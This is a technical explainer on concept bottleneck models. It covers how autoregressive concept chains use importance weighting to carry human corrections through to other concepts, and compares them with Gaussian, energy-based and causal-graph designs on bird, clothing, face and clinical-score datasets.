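Sampling allows several possible values for an uncertain concept, whereas a greedy chain keeps only one. But according to *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), drawing samples from the chain takes so much computation that the label predictor has to be trained independently. Independent training is therefore the practical choice here, and it also protects against leakage.

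### Why corrections have to work backwards

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept doesn't change the predictions for the others. Vandenhirtz and colleagues give the example of a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over. If a person tells the model that the bird's main colour is yellow, the model should raise its probability for a yellow crown, but it doesn't.

The user then has to correct related concepts one by one. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that a standard bird model needed an average of 13 corrections per image to raise accuracy from about 68% to 90%. They attribute much of this burden to treating each correction separately.

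When a person corrects one concept, the chain automatically uses the corrected value to predict later concepts. If a person sets "fur" to 1 in the blurry photograph, the network for "scales" receives that value, and the probability of scales drops from 0.39 to 0.05.

An autoregressive concept predictor doesn't pass corrections backward to concepts it has already drawn. If a person sets "scales" to 1, the model still draws "fur" before it reaches the corrected concept. Overwriting "scales" would therefore leave 60% of the concept lists describing an animal with both fur and scales, a combination to which the model assigns only a 3% probability.

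One solution is to draw complete lists without the correction and throw away those that conflict with it. About 78 of the 200 lists include scales, and six of these also include fur, which gives the right answer. But if the model had given scales a probability of 0.001, most batches of 200 would contain no usable list. Havasi and colleagues instead put the correction into every list and weight the lists differently.

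### Deriving the weights

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. We weight each sample by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second.

Let S be the set of corrected concepts and v_k the value that the person entered for concept k. We want the distribution of concept lists given the input and all of the corrections, v. For any list that agrees with the corrections, this is

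p(c|x, v) = p(c|x) / p(v|x),

where p(c|x) is the full chain-rule product. The sampling procedure fixes the corrected concepts and draws only the rest, so its probability for the same list contains only the factors of the uncorrected concepts:

q(c) = Π_{k not in S} p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1})

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels every factor that belongs to an uncorrected concept. What remains is

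Π_{k in S} p(v_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1}) / p(v|x).

The denominator p(v|x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for every list. We can drop it from the weights and later divide by their sum. The weight of list m is then

w_m = Π_{k in S} p(v_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1}),

with the earlier concepts taken from that list, and the corrected label prediction is

p(y|x, v) ≈ Σ_m w_m · p(y|c^(m)) / Σ_m w_m.

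A list therefore counts for more if its earlier concepts made the correction likely. The full procedure goes like this:

1. Start a new list with a weight of 1.
2. Go through the concepts in order. If the person did not correct a concept, draw its value as usual.
3. If the person did correct it, compute the probability of the corrected value given the list so far. Multiply the weight by this probability, then enter the corrected value.
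4. Pass the finished list to the label predictor, and keep its label probabilities and the weight.
5. Repeat until there are 200 lists, then take the weighted average of the label probabilities.

Havasi and colleagues call this normalised importance sampling. Bayesian network researchers, who study probability models built from the same kind of conditional factors, call it likelihood weighting. It generates every list from scratch, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) generates each sample by slightly changing the previous one.

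### A worked correction

Suppose a person looks at the blurry photograph and sets "scales" to 1. The model still draws "fur" with probability 0.6, then weights each list by the probability it would have given to "scales" being 1.

| | Lists with fur | Lists without fur |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number out of 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Weight of each list | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Total weight | 6 | 72 |
| Share of the total weight | 8% | 92% |

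The probability of fur has fallen from 0.6 to 6/78, or about 0.08. The exact answer from the first table is the same, 0.03/0.39.

The weights have a large effect on the label. Suppose the label predictor gives "reptile" a probability of 0.95 for an animal with scales and no fur, and 0.5 for the odd combination of scales and fur. The weighted average is 0.92. The unweighted average would be 0.68, because most of the lists would describe an animal with both scales and fur.

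The price is precision, because the 120 lists with fur now contribute very little. A common way to measure this is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as precise. Here it is 78²/65.1, or about 93. That's fewer than 200, but more than the 78 that would remain after discarding the lists without scales.

The average weight estimates the probability that the model gave to the correction before anyone made it, which is 78/200 = 0.39 in this example. A very low average weight means that the correction was unlikely under the model.

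### When a few lists carry all the weight

Surprising corrections can leave the model with almost no useful samples. Suppose the model is 99% sure of fur, and the probability of scales is 0.1% with fur and 90% without. Once a person marks scales as present, the probability of fur should fall to about 10%. But only about two of the 200 lists will lack fur, and those two will have about 90% of the weight, so the effective sample size is between two and three.

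It can also go wrong without lowering the effective sample size. There is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that all 200 lists include fur. The weights are then equal, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 200, even though every list describes a furry animal with scales. The model would still predict fur with certainty. The low average weight, 0.001, would be a warning sign to anyone who checked it.

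This is awkward, because confident mistakes are the ones that people most need to correct.

Several corrections can have the same effect even if none of them is very surprising, because their probabilities multiply. Suppose there are five separate pairs of concepts that each behave like fur and scales in the worked example, and a person corrects the second concept in every pair. Each correction cuts the effective sample size by about 53%, so after five corrections the 200 lists have an effective sample size of only four or five. Getting back to 93 would take more than 4,000 lists.

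The problem grows with the number of uncertain concepts that come before the corrected ones, not simply with the number of corrections. If a person corrects the first ten concepts in the chain, every list starts with the same ten values, so all the weights are equal. If the person corrects every concept, all the lists are identical and there is nothing left to estimate. The problem is worst when a person corrects late concepts and leaves many uncertain early ones uncorrected.

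In the main test by Havasi and colleagues, the corrections appear to follow the order of the chain. If so, the weights are equal and the test does not evaluate the weighting. An extra experiment provides better evidence. They trained the chain in reverse order, so that the first corrections applied to its last concepts. Corrections still worked on both datasets, but the reversed bird model did slightly worse after ten groups of corrections, and raising the number of lists from 200 to 1,000 did not eliminate the difference.

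Havasi and colleagues conclude that the original order may be easier to learn. That's plausible, but the weights may have degenerated so badly that even five times as many lists were too few. Reporting the effective sample size would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What the chain does about leakage

The protection against leakage comes from hard concepts and independent training, not from the chain itself, and both work the same way with an ordinary concept predictor. If a chain passed its probabilities to a label predictor and the two were trained jointly, the probabilities could encode the label.

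The chain's contribution is to recover accuracy that hard models lose. The following equation is true for any set of concepts:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(y|c, x)

If the concept set is complete, p(y|c) can replace p(y|c, x), so p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x) p(y|c). A hard model computes exactly this sum. With a complete concept set and the correct p(c|x) and p(y|c), it could match the best possible network without any leakage.

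When concepts still depend on each other given the input, a chain can represent the correct p(c|x), but an independent predictor can't. Soft models can work around this limitation by using their probabilities to encode "one or the other", but a correction destroys that code. The chain can achieve some of the accuracy that soft models gain by leaking, but without leakage. In the results of Havasi and colleagues, it closed most or all of the accuracy gap.

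The chain does nothing about missing concepts. Even a perfect one can't separate cats from dogs by "fur" and "tail" alone.

### Does the order matter?

In theory, the chain can predict the concepts in any order. If the chain for the blurry photograph starts with scales instead, it needs three different probabilities: 0.39 for scales, about 0.08 for fur if there are scales, and about 0.93 for fur if there are none. Multiplying these gives the same probabilities for the four combinations as before.

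Read and colleagues point out that this equivalence needs the true probabilities and an exhaustive search over lists. Real chains don't search exhaustively, and their networks only approximate the probabilities. Some orders are easier to approximate than others. In the earlier example of the linear classifier, "at least one is present" has to come before "exactly one is present". In the reverse order, the classifier for "exactly one" fails because it can't use the "at least one" prediction as an input.

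*OrderGPT* (2026) proves a version of this point for variables that form a sequence, each depending directly on its neighbours. A predictor of limited size that follows the sequence can reach a strictly lower loss than one of the same size trained on random orders. The proof compares one good order with an average over all orders, so it doesn't show how much a particular bad order would harm a concept model's predictions.

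The order of the tags can have a large effect on accuracy, and the effect is hard to predict. On a dataset with six tags, which have 720 possible orders, Read and colleagues found that swapping two tags at the end of one order lowered accuracy considerably, while two very different orders did about equally well. These chains were greedy, so a chain that samples may be less sensitive to order.

Nobody can try every order for a realistic concept set. The 22 concepts of the early warning score have about 10²¹ of them. Several shortcuts exist, and each has a weakness:

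- **Easy concepts first.** This reduces the number of errors that reach later networks. But Read and colleagues note that a poorly predicted tag can still be a very useful input for others, which is a reason to put it early.
- **Follow the correlations.** Measurements of statistical dependence show which concepts belong together, but not which of them should come first.
- **Search.** A program can swap concepts and keep the changes that help, but it has to retrain part of the chain for every trial.
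- **Average many random orders.** This protects against a bad order, but doesn't find a good one.

Another option is to drop the order and predict each concept from all the others. Such a model has no first concept, so it has to start from a guess and repeatedly update the concepts with Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC. According to Read and colleagues, this can take hundreds or thousands of rounds for every input.

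### Errors that spread down the chain

The networks train on the true values of earlier concepts but receive generated values at prediction time. In a greedy chain, an early mistake becomes a false input to every later classifier and can cause further mistakes. *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019) reports that this can seriously harm performance, especially when there are many labels or accuracy per label is low. A bird model with 112 concepts has many labels.

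Sampling changes the problem, and the 2019 paper leaves open how far its findings apply to probabilistic chains. If every probability in a chain is correct, sampling adds no systematic error. A 60% chance of fur puts fur in about 60% of the lists, and scales appear in about 39%. But if the first network overconfidently gives fur a probability of 0.9, the probability of scales falls from 0.39 to about 0.14, even though the network for scales is perfect.

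Longer chains are also more likely to produce a list of concepts unlike any in the training data. After the majority vote, the bird training data contains at most 200 different lists, one per species. If each of the 112 draws has a 0.1% chance of picking a value that fits no species, about 11% of the lists will contain at least one such value. The later networks must then predict from a combination that never occurred in training, though they still receive the photograph, which should limit the resulting errors.

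The remedy in the 2019 paper is to train each classifier on predicted earlier tags instead of true ones. This did not help consistently, but it seemed to help on the datasets where spreading errors were a problem.

A concept model that copied this remedy would probably respond worse to corrections. Its later networks would learn what a *predicted* "fur" implies, given the predictor's typical mistakes, but a person making a correction supplies the true value. Training on true concepts suits interventions better, for the same reason it suits the label predictor.

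The weighting treats every correction as certain, so a person's mistaken correction can spread too, changing the predictions for related concepts. An ordinary bottleneck would confine the mistake to a single concept. Bogani and colleagues' sparrow experiment showed that people do make such mistakes.

### Waiting for the previous concept

A chain has to compute the 112 bird concepts one after another, because each network takes the earlier values as input, whereas an independent predictor can compute them all at once. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) names this as a disadvantage. The 200 lists don't depend on each other, so a computer can generate them in parallel, and Inception has to process the photograph only once. But the 112 steps within each list have to run in sequence, and the lists have to be drawn again after a correction. Training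 avoids this delay because the true values of the earlier concepts are already known.

### Conditioning is not causation

Correcting a concept gives the model a fact that was already true of the animal in the photograph, and the model updates its other predictions to fit. In causal research, by contrast, an intervention changes something in the world. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls the first operation a ground-truth intervention and the second a do-intervention. A do-intervention sets a concept to a fixed value regardless of the truth, and can help estimate the concept's causal effect on a task.

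In the fur example, learning that an animal has scales makes fur unlikely, but gluing scales onto a ferret would not remove its fur. If the order "fur, then scales" described cause and effect, forcing scales to be present would leave the probability of fur at 0.6, which is what the sampling procedure gives before weighting. With the order reversed, the same causal reading would give 0.08. A causal answer would therefore depend on an order that somebody may have chosen for convenience, whereas the weighted answer is 0.08 with either order.

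Havasi and colleagues say that their model covers only statistical relationships between concepts and can't answer questions about what would have happened if a concept had been different. The overview in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes other designs that try to learn directed causal relationships between concepts.

Even when treated only as a statistical inference, the update can be wrong for an unusual case. A pangolin has scales and hair on its belly. If a person corrects "scales" to present on a photograph of one, the chain will lower the probability of "fur", because the two rarely occur together in the training data, and the person will then have to correct "fur" as well.

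## Does autoregressive prediction work, and how does it compare with other models of concept dependence?

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tested their autoregressive model on the bird photographs and the early warning score. The table gives the results as percentages. Concept accuracy is joint, so a bird photograph counts as correct only if the model gets all 112 concepts right.

| Model | Birds: concepts | Birds: label | Warning score: concepts | Warning score: label |
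|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| Soft joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Hard autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

The autoregressive model has the best concept accuracy on both tasks. It also has the best label accuracy on the warning score task, and on the bird task it comes within a point of the best soft model.

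The warning score gives the cleaner evidence that the chain helps. Three soft models (independent, sequential, and joint with λ = 1) and the plain hard model all reached 38.7% joint concept accuracy, which looks like a ceiling for predictors that treat concepts separately. The chain exceeded it by 2.3 points. But the task's main dependence is that a patient can't have two severities of the same abnormality at once, and the grouped probabilities of Ragkousis and Parbhoo would also rule out those combinations with a much simpler model.

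The 0.1% figure for the leakiest bird model needs some caution. Koh and colleagues reported an average concept error of 3.1% for a joint model with the same λ. If errors were independent, that rate would leave about 3% of concept lists fully correct, while 0.1% would imply an error rate nearer 6%. The two versions of this model therefore probably differed in some way.

The comparison with the plain hard model isn't perfectly controlled. In the autoregressive bird model, each concept has its own small network with a hidden layer, while the plain model predicts concepts directly from the image network. Some of the gain could therefore come from the hidden layers rather than the earlier concepts.

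### Corrections and training costs

When Havasi and colleagues corrected one group of concepts after another, the autoregressive model had the best label accuracy on both tasks. The sequential and joint soft models still mispredicted labels after receiving every true concept.

The chain's lead over the plain hard model must disappear by the end of such a test, because once a person has supplied every concept, the concept predictor contributes nothing and both models rely on a label predictor trained on true concepts. The chain is useful when corrections are few, which is probably the normal case, since the people in Bogani and colleagues' experiments edited infrequently.

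The extra accuracy is expensive. Multiplying the reported time per epoch (one pass through the training data) by the number of epochs gives these rough totals for one graphics processor:

| Model | Warning score, per epoch | Warning score, 20 epochs | Birds, per epoch | Bird epochs | Birds, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 24 s | 8 min | 53 s | 60 | 53 min |
| Hard | 27 s | 9 min | 51 s | 150 | 2 h 8 min |
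| Hard autoregressive | 173 s | 58 min | 83 s | 200 | 4 h 37 min |

The 22 additional networks make each epoch more than six times as long on the warning score, because the rest of the model is tiny. On the birds, the chain adds only about 60% per epoch, because the large image network takes up most of the time. Much of the difference in total training time on the birds comes from training for more epochs.

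### Bird concepts as a code for the species

After the majority vote, every photograph of a species has the same 112 annotations. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a linear classifier predicts the species from the true concepts with 100% accuracy, so no two species share the same list of annotations. Predicting the whole list correctly therefore amounts to identifying the species.

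This is probably why the autoregressive model's joint concept accuracy and label accuracy are nearly equal. The plain hard model named the right species from a concept list that contained an error for at least 11.5% of photographs (79.5 − 68.0), compared with at least 0.3% for the autoregressive model. Autoregressive prediction raised joint concept accuracy by 13.4 points but label accuracy by only 2.2, so it seems mostly to have corrected lists that were already good enough to identify the bird.

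Eight yes-or-no concepts can distinguish up to 256 species, so a well-chosen handful can identify one of 200. Each species has a fixed set of concept values, so once an autoregressive chain has drawn enough concepts to identify the species, the later networks can fill in the rest without detecting anything in the photograph.

A much simpler system, an ordinary network that predicts the species plus a table of each species' concepts, would do about as well on both joint concept accuracy and label accuracy. The two accuracies would be equal by construction. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network had an error of 17.5%, so both would be 82.5%, slightly above the autoregressive model's 81.4% and 81.7%. These figures come from different studies, and a one-point gap means little. However, the concepts in such a system would not explain its predictions, because it would look them up after predicting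 the species.

We therefore can't tell from high joint accuracy on this dataset whether a chain detects wing colour and beak shape or recognises the species and fills in its concept values. The effects of corrections are ambiguous in the same way, because a few true values can be enough to identify the species, which makes it unusually easy for a correction to spread to other concepts.

This matters because 72 of the 123 papers on concept models examined in *Measuring What Matters* used these photographs, more than used any other dataset. The same paper describes the dataset as having noisy annotations, missing values (such as "not visible"), subjective concepts and no clear practical use for corrections.

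### Concepts that vary from image to image

Later studies tested the chain on concepts that vary within a class. Vandenhirtz and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with 143 concepts that a language model proposed. CLIP annotated each image separately, by comparing how well the image matched each concept with how well it matched the concept's negation. These annotations contain errors, but the class doesn't determine them.

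Here the chain did slightly worse than a plain hard model, with an average accuracy per concept of 85.3% against 85.5% and a label accuracy of 68.9% against 69.7%. On the birds, the same researchers found that the chain raised label accuracy from 67.7% to 69.2%, a gain similar to the 2022 one. Both figures are well below those of Havasi and colleagues, probably because these researchers used a smaller image network. They trained the plain model jointly and the chain independently, which may explain some of the difference on either dataset.

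The researchers also tested the chain on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using 892 concepts. There, however, its accuracy fell at first as they corrected concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that this happened because the label predictor, which was trained independently, was a poor match for concept predictions learned from noisy annotations.

A short chain did much better on photographs of faces. Kalampalikis and colleagues used seven facial attributes, such as high cheekbones, to predict whether a person was smiling. The chain reached 81.4% label accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a standard soft model, so a chain can work even when concepts vary. The weaker results may come from long chains, noisy annotations or both, but the experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

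Vandenhirtz and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether concepts that a model rates as 70% likely are present about 70% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was larger for the chain than for the plain hard model on the birds (2.7 against 2.4 percentage points) and on CIFAR-10 (6.1 against 4.9). On their synthetic data, the chain's gap was much smaller (13.5 against 22.4). Calibration is especially important for a chain because its probabilities determine how much each sampled list counts after a correction.

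### A joint Gaussian over the concepts

The closest rival to the chain is the stochastic concept bottleneck model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues. It replaces the sequence of predictions with a single joint distribution. For each input, a network outputs a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, whose entries state how strongly each pair of logits varies together. These define a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution:

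η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)),

where η is the list of logits, μ the means and Σ the covariance matrix. A prediction goes like this:

1. Draw a complete list of logits from the distribution.
2. Turn each logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, and draw a 0 or 1 with that probability.
3. Pass the zeros and ones to the label predictor.
4. Repeat 100 times and average the label probabilities.

Step 1 produces all the logits at once, however many concepts there are. This makes sampling fast enough to use during training, and the researchers train the concept and label predictors jointly. A draw of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so they use a smooth approximation during training. They also penalise large off-diagonal entries in the inverse of the covariance matrix, to make the model less likely to fit accidental relationships.

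In one version, the covariance matrix changes with the input. Another version uses a single matrix for the whole dataset, which a person can inspect to see which concepts are correlated. The first version was more accurate on all three datasets.

### How a Gaussian model spreads a correction

If a person corrects concept i, the model replaces its logit with a new value η′_i and shifts the mean of every other concept j:

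new μ_j = μ_j + (Σ_ji / Σ_ii) · (η′_i − μ_i).

The shift is proportional to the covariance between the two concepts and to how far the correction moved the first logit. The uncertainty about concept j also shrinks. For several corrections at once, the same formula uses blocks of the covariance matrix. The concepts have no order, so a correction updates every related concept directly, without the reweighting that a chain needs.

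But the person enters only "present" or "absent", and the formula needs a number. The usual choice is the 5th or 95th percentile of the training values, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that this can move the logit in the wrong direction. Suppose the model already gives "yellow primary colour" a logit of 4, and the 95th percentile is 3. A person who confirms that the bird is yellow would then lower the logit to 3, and the model would lower its probability for a yellow crown.

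They instead choose the logit that makes the entered value most likely, while staying within a 99% confidence region around the model's prediction and never moving the logit in the wrong direction. For a single correction, this moves the logit 2.58 standard deviations from its mean. On the bird data, corrections worked better with this rule than with percentiles.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of logit matters. Suppose the mean logits are −0.5 for "yellow primary colour" and −1 for "yellow crown", both have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3. A person marks the primary colour as yellow:

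| Update | Probability of a yellow crown |
|---|---|
| Before the correction | 35% |
| Exact conditional probability | 51% |
| Primary colour logit set to 2 | 66% |
| Primary colour logit set to 4.65, the edge of the 99% region | 90% |

The exact figure is how often the crown is yellow among the model's draws in which the primary colour is yellow. A chain that had learned the same probabilities would also give 51%. The 99% rule shifts the prediction much further because it treats a yes as evidence of an extremely high logit, although many moderate logits would also produce a yes.

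Overshooting does little harm on the bird data, where a few concepts identify the species and so determine the rest. It could be a serious problem when concepts are only loosely related. On a dataset of animal photographs, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the Gaussian model's concept predictions got slightly worse after the first corrections, then recovered with further corrections. That experiment appears to have used percentiles, so either overshooting or shifts in the wrong direction could be responsible.

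A correction can also spread too little, because the covariance matrix describes only what remains uncertain about one photograph. Yellow breasts and yellow bellies may occur together across the dataset, but if the model's errors on the two are unrelated within a given photograph, correcting one won't change the other. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* raises this limitation for concepts and unnamed extra variables, and the same reasoning applies to two named concepts.

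### Adding a covariance matrix to an existing model

Hoffmann and colleagues found that they could build a Gaussian model from a trained concept bottleneck model. They froze the trained model, used its concept logits as the means, and trained only a small module to predict the covariance matrix. On the bird data, they compared this post-hoc version with the original model and with a fully trained Gaussian model. The intervention score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average label accuracy as corrections accumulate.

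| Model | Label accuracy | Intervention score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 2 h |
| Gaussian, trained in full | 65.5% | 0.967 | 2 h 16 min |
| Post-hoc Gaussian | 68.4% | 0.968 | 12 min |
| Post-hoc, trained with simulated corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 3 h 55 min |

The 12 minutes are in addition to the two hours spent training the original model. After only the first few corrections, when spreading corrections to other concepts matters most, the post-hoc version did worse than the fully trained one, though its score over the whole curve was marginally higher. Simulated corrections helped, but took almost twice as long as training the original model.

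Hoffmann and colleagues point out that switching the covariance module off restores the original model's predictions exactly, so a hospital could keep a model that a regulator had already approved. They tested the method on only one dataset and did not compare it with an autoregressive model.

### Chains against Gaussians

Two groups have compared the chain and the Gaussian model directly. The first three rows of the table come from Vandenhirtz and colleagues, who invented the Gaussian model. The other four come from Kalampalikis and colleagues, who were promoting a third design. Concept accuracy is the average per concept. The clothing images come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures, with either 8 or 11 concepts.

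| Task | Concepts: chain | Concepts: Gaussian | Label: chain | Label: Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 62.2% | 62.4% | 59.6% | 59.0% |
| Birds | 95.3% | 95.2% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Clothing, concepts missing | 98.9% | 98.9% | 52.3% | 57.7% |
| Clothing, complete | 98.0% | 97.5% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Birds, different training setup | 94.2% | 90.3% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
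| Faces | 80.6% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 76.6% |

Of the seven rows, the chain predicts concepts at least as well as the Gaussian model in five and labels worse in five, though several of these gaps are too small to matter. The overall pattern suggests that the training scheme matters more than how each model represents dependence. The Gaussian model's label predictor trains on sampled concepts and can adapt to their typical errors, whereas the chain's trains only on true concepts.

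Joint training may also have let the Gaussian model leak. In the second bird comparison, it gets about two-thirds more individual concepts wrong than the chain but is more accurate on the label. Leakage through hard concepts would produce this pattern, because hard concepts leak through wrong predictions. Kalampalikis and colleagues also found that this model lost accuracy on the birds after some corrections, which is another common symptom of leakage, though neither observation proves that the model leaked. Training both designs independently would be a fairer test, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that their model allows it.

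Vandenhirtz and colleagues found the Gaussian model clearly better when only a few concepts were corrected. The chain improved faster than a plain hard model, but it matched or overtook the Gaussian one only when nearly every concept had its true value. Its performance at that point is due to the independently trained label predictor, not the chain. In this test, the researchers corrected the concept whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5, so different models received different corrections. The Gaussian model still performed better when they chose concepts at random, though all the models improved more slowly.

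The Gaussian model predicts much faster than the autoregressive chain. On the bird dataset, the chain took 15 times as long to process the test set as either the Gaussian model or the plain hard model. All three took about the same time for one pass through the training data.

Training times look different in the other study. Kalampalikis and colleagues report them as multiples of the time for a standard soft model:

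| Task | Number of concepts | Chain | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, concepts missing | 8 | 5.3 | 27.5 |
| Clothing, complete | 11 | 7.9 | 28.0 |
| Birds | 112 | 14.1 | 9.2 |
| Faces | 7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The image network stayed frozen during training, so the concept and label predictors account for a larger share of the time than in a model that trains every layer. The chain is slower than the Gaussian only on the task with many concepts. Memory use was similar, at 1.25 and 1.30 times that of the soft model on the bird dataset, although a covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts.

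### What each model can express

The Gaussian model represents only pairwise dependence between concepts, using a covariance matrix that has 6,216 distinct pairs for 112 concepts. An autoregressive chain can represent any dependence among any number of concepts if its networks are flexible enough.

Suppose two concepts are each present with probability 0.5, independently of each other, and a third is present when exactly one of the two is. Every pair of these concepts is independent, so every covariance between concepts in the best-fitting Gaussian is zero. The Gaussian model therefore gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8, though only four can occur. An autoregressive chain predicts the third concept from the sampled values of the other two, so a small network can get it right every time.

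That example is contrived, but Gaussian models also have difficulty with groups of three or more exclusive concepts, such as mild, moderate and severe fever. A Gaussian can represent two exclusive concepts by making one logit rise whenever the other falls. Three logits can't all move opposite to one another, because if the second moves opposite to the first, and the third moves opposite to the second, then the first and third move together. A Gaussian can make the forbidden combinations less common but can't exclude them when all three concepts are real possibilities.

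A more flexible model doesn't always predict better. Vandenhirtz and colleagues argue that restricting a model to simple pairwise relationships makes it less likely to overfit. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since the autoregressive model had lower concept accuracy than theirs. But on their synthetic data, the autoregressive model had the best label accuracy and calibration before any correction, even though they generated the concepts from a Gaussian, which should favour their own model.

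### Energy-based models

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, score whole combinations of input, concepts and label instead of predicting them in stages. Energy is a number that measures how badly things fit together, so lower is better. The model adds up three energies:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c · E_concept(x, c) + λ_g · E_global(c, y).

The class energy measures how well the label fits the image, and the concept energy does the same for each concept separately. Only the global energy, which takes the label and all the concepts together, can learn how concepts depend on each other.

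The model predicts by searching for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. It treats them as numbers between 0 and 1, adjusts them by gradient descent, and rounds the result. When a person corrects a concept, the model holds that value fixed and adjusts the other concepts and the label to fit. The same energies can be used to compute conditional probabilities that a standard bottleneck can't provide, such as the probability of a black crown given that the bird is a Kentucky warbler with a black bill.

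The global network can in principle capture dependence among any number of concepts, as a chain can, but without needing to order them. Training it exactly would require summing over every combination of concepts and classes, so Xu and colleagues use only a sample of them.

The class energy also lets the image affect the label without going through the concepts. Correcting a concept changes the global energy, but the class energy can outweigh that change and leave the predicted label the same. The displayed concepts therefore can't fully explain the prediction, even if they are all correct.

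Xu and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier models on real datasets. Two later groups had less success. Kalampalikis and colleagues tried to include an energy-based model in their comparison but couldn't get satisfactory results in their setup. *Measuring What Matters* tested one on its fictional robots, with the following label accuracies:

| Concepts used | Model | No correction | At most one | At most three | All |
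|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labelling rule itself | Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| The labelling rule itself | Energy-based | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| A list that annotators might make | Standard bottleneck | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| A list that annotators might make | Energy-based | 74.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

The first few corrections help the standard model a great deal and the energy-based model hardly at all, though they should help the energy-based model most if corrections spread well. A first correction also makes the energy-based model switch from the image to the concepts, which throws away useful information. The robots may be a poor test of spreading, because correcting one body part often gives little information about the others.

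The incomplete list also reduced the energy-based model's label accuracy before correction. The model uses the same internal representation of the image to predict the concepts and the label. When the researchers retrained it without the concept terms in its loss, this accuracy rose by 8 points.

### Causal graphs

Autoregressive chains, Gaussian models and energy-based models all learn which concepts occur together. Causal models are also meant to capture which concepts influence which others. In 2025, Dominici and colleagues introduced causal concept graph models, which arrange the concepts in a directed graph so that a correction to one concept propagates to those downstream. An expert can supply the graph, or the model can learn it from data.

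Whether the graph is given or learned can make a large difference. In tests by Kalampalikis and colleagues, a causal concept graph model reached 90.3% label accuracy on the complete clothing task with a given graph, but only 67.9% with a learned one. On faces, both versions reached about 82%, similar to the autoregressive chain. The models pass on vectors instead of zeros and ones and have a side channel, so their accuracy doesn't show how much the graph itself contributes. They were too slow to train on the 112 bird concepts.

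*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes causal transparency from causal reliability. A model is causally transparent to a user who can understand the causal structure of its decision-making, and causally reliable if that structure also matches the world. For example, a model that clearly shows an arrow from one concept to another would be transparent but unreliable if the two concepts were independent.

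Kalampalikis and colleagues describe the design proposed in that work as a loop-free graph with linear relationships. It performed well on both clothing tasks, with about 92% label accuracy. On faces, its accuracy was 76.2%, lower than the autoregressive chain's, and corrections had almost no effect until more than five of the seven concepts were set to their true values. The researchers could not apply it to the bird concepts because their graph for that task links related concepts in both directions.

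A causal graph isn't obviously better than an autoregressive chain for correcting a prediction. If a person reports that a patient has a fever, the model should raise its estimate of an infection, even though infection causes fever and not the reverse. Passing the correction only from causes to effects would miss this. A reliable causal graph is more useful for do-interventions, such as bringing the fever down with a drug.

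### Writing the relationships in by hand

Kalampalikis and colleagues instead let the designer specify, in a graph, which concepts may influence each other and which classes each concept may affect. The network has only the connections in the graph. For example, the class "T-shirt" depends directly only on the concept "tops". The probabilities of mutually exclusive concepts add up to 1.

Without a side channel, this model reached 71.1% label accuracy on the bird dataset, slightly above the Gaussian model and well above the autoregressive chain. It also trained in about a sixth of the chain's time. But its concept accuracy was only 85.7%, and it passes probabilities to its label predictor, so some of its label accuracy could again come from leakage.

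On the clothing task with missing concepts, limiting which concepts affect which classes seemed to reduce leakage. The true concepts allow 60% accuracy on this task. A version that restricted only the links between concepts reached 90.3%, a clear sign of leakage, while restricting the links from concepts to classes lowered accuracy to about 57%. The method requires knowing the right graph, which is easier for eight kinds of clothing than for 112 bird attributes.

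Singhi and colleagues proposed a less demanding method, concept realignment, to reduce the burden of repeated corrections. It trains a module to make the other concept predictions consistent with a person's corrections. Neither head-to-head study included it, so how it compares with a chain or a Gaussian is unknown.

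## How does a side channel restore accuracy, and what does it cost?

An autoregressive concept predictor can't make up for missing concepts. Soft models do so by leaking the missing information through their concept values. Havasi and colleagues instead add a side channel, a separate path for that information, so that the concept values can stay zeros and ones. Other papers call this path a residual.

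### Unnamed variables beside the concepts

The side channel consists of L extra yes-or-no variables, written z. These variables are latent, meaning that nobody names or annotates them. The network that predicts the concepts from the input x also predicts z, and the label predictor receives c and z together. Training maximises

log p(c|x) + log Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|c, z),

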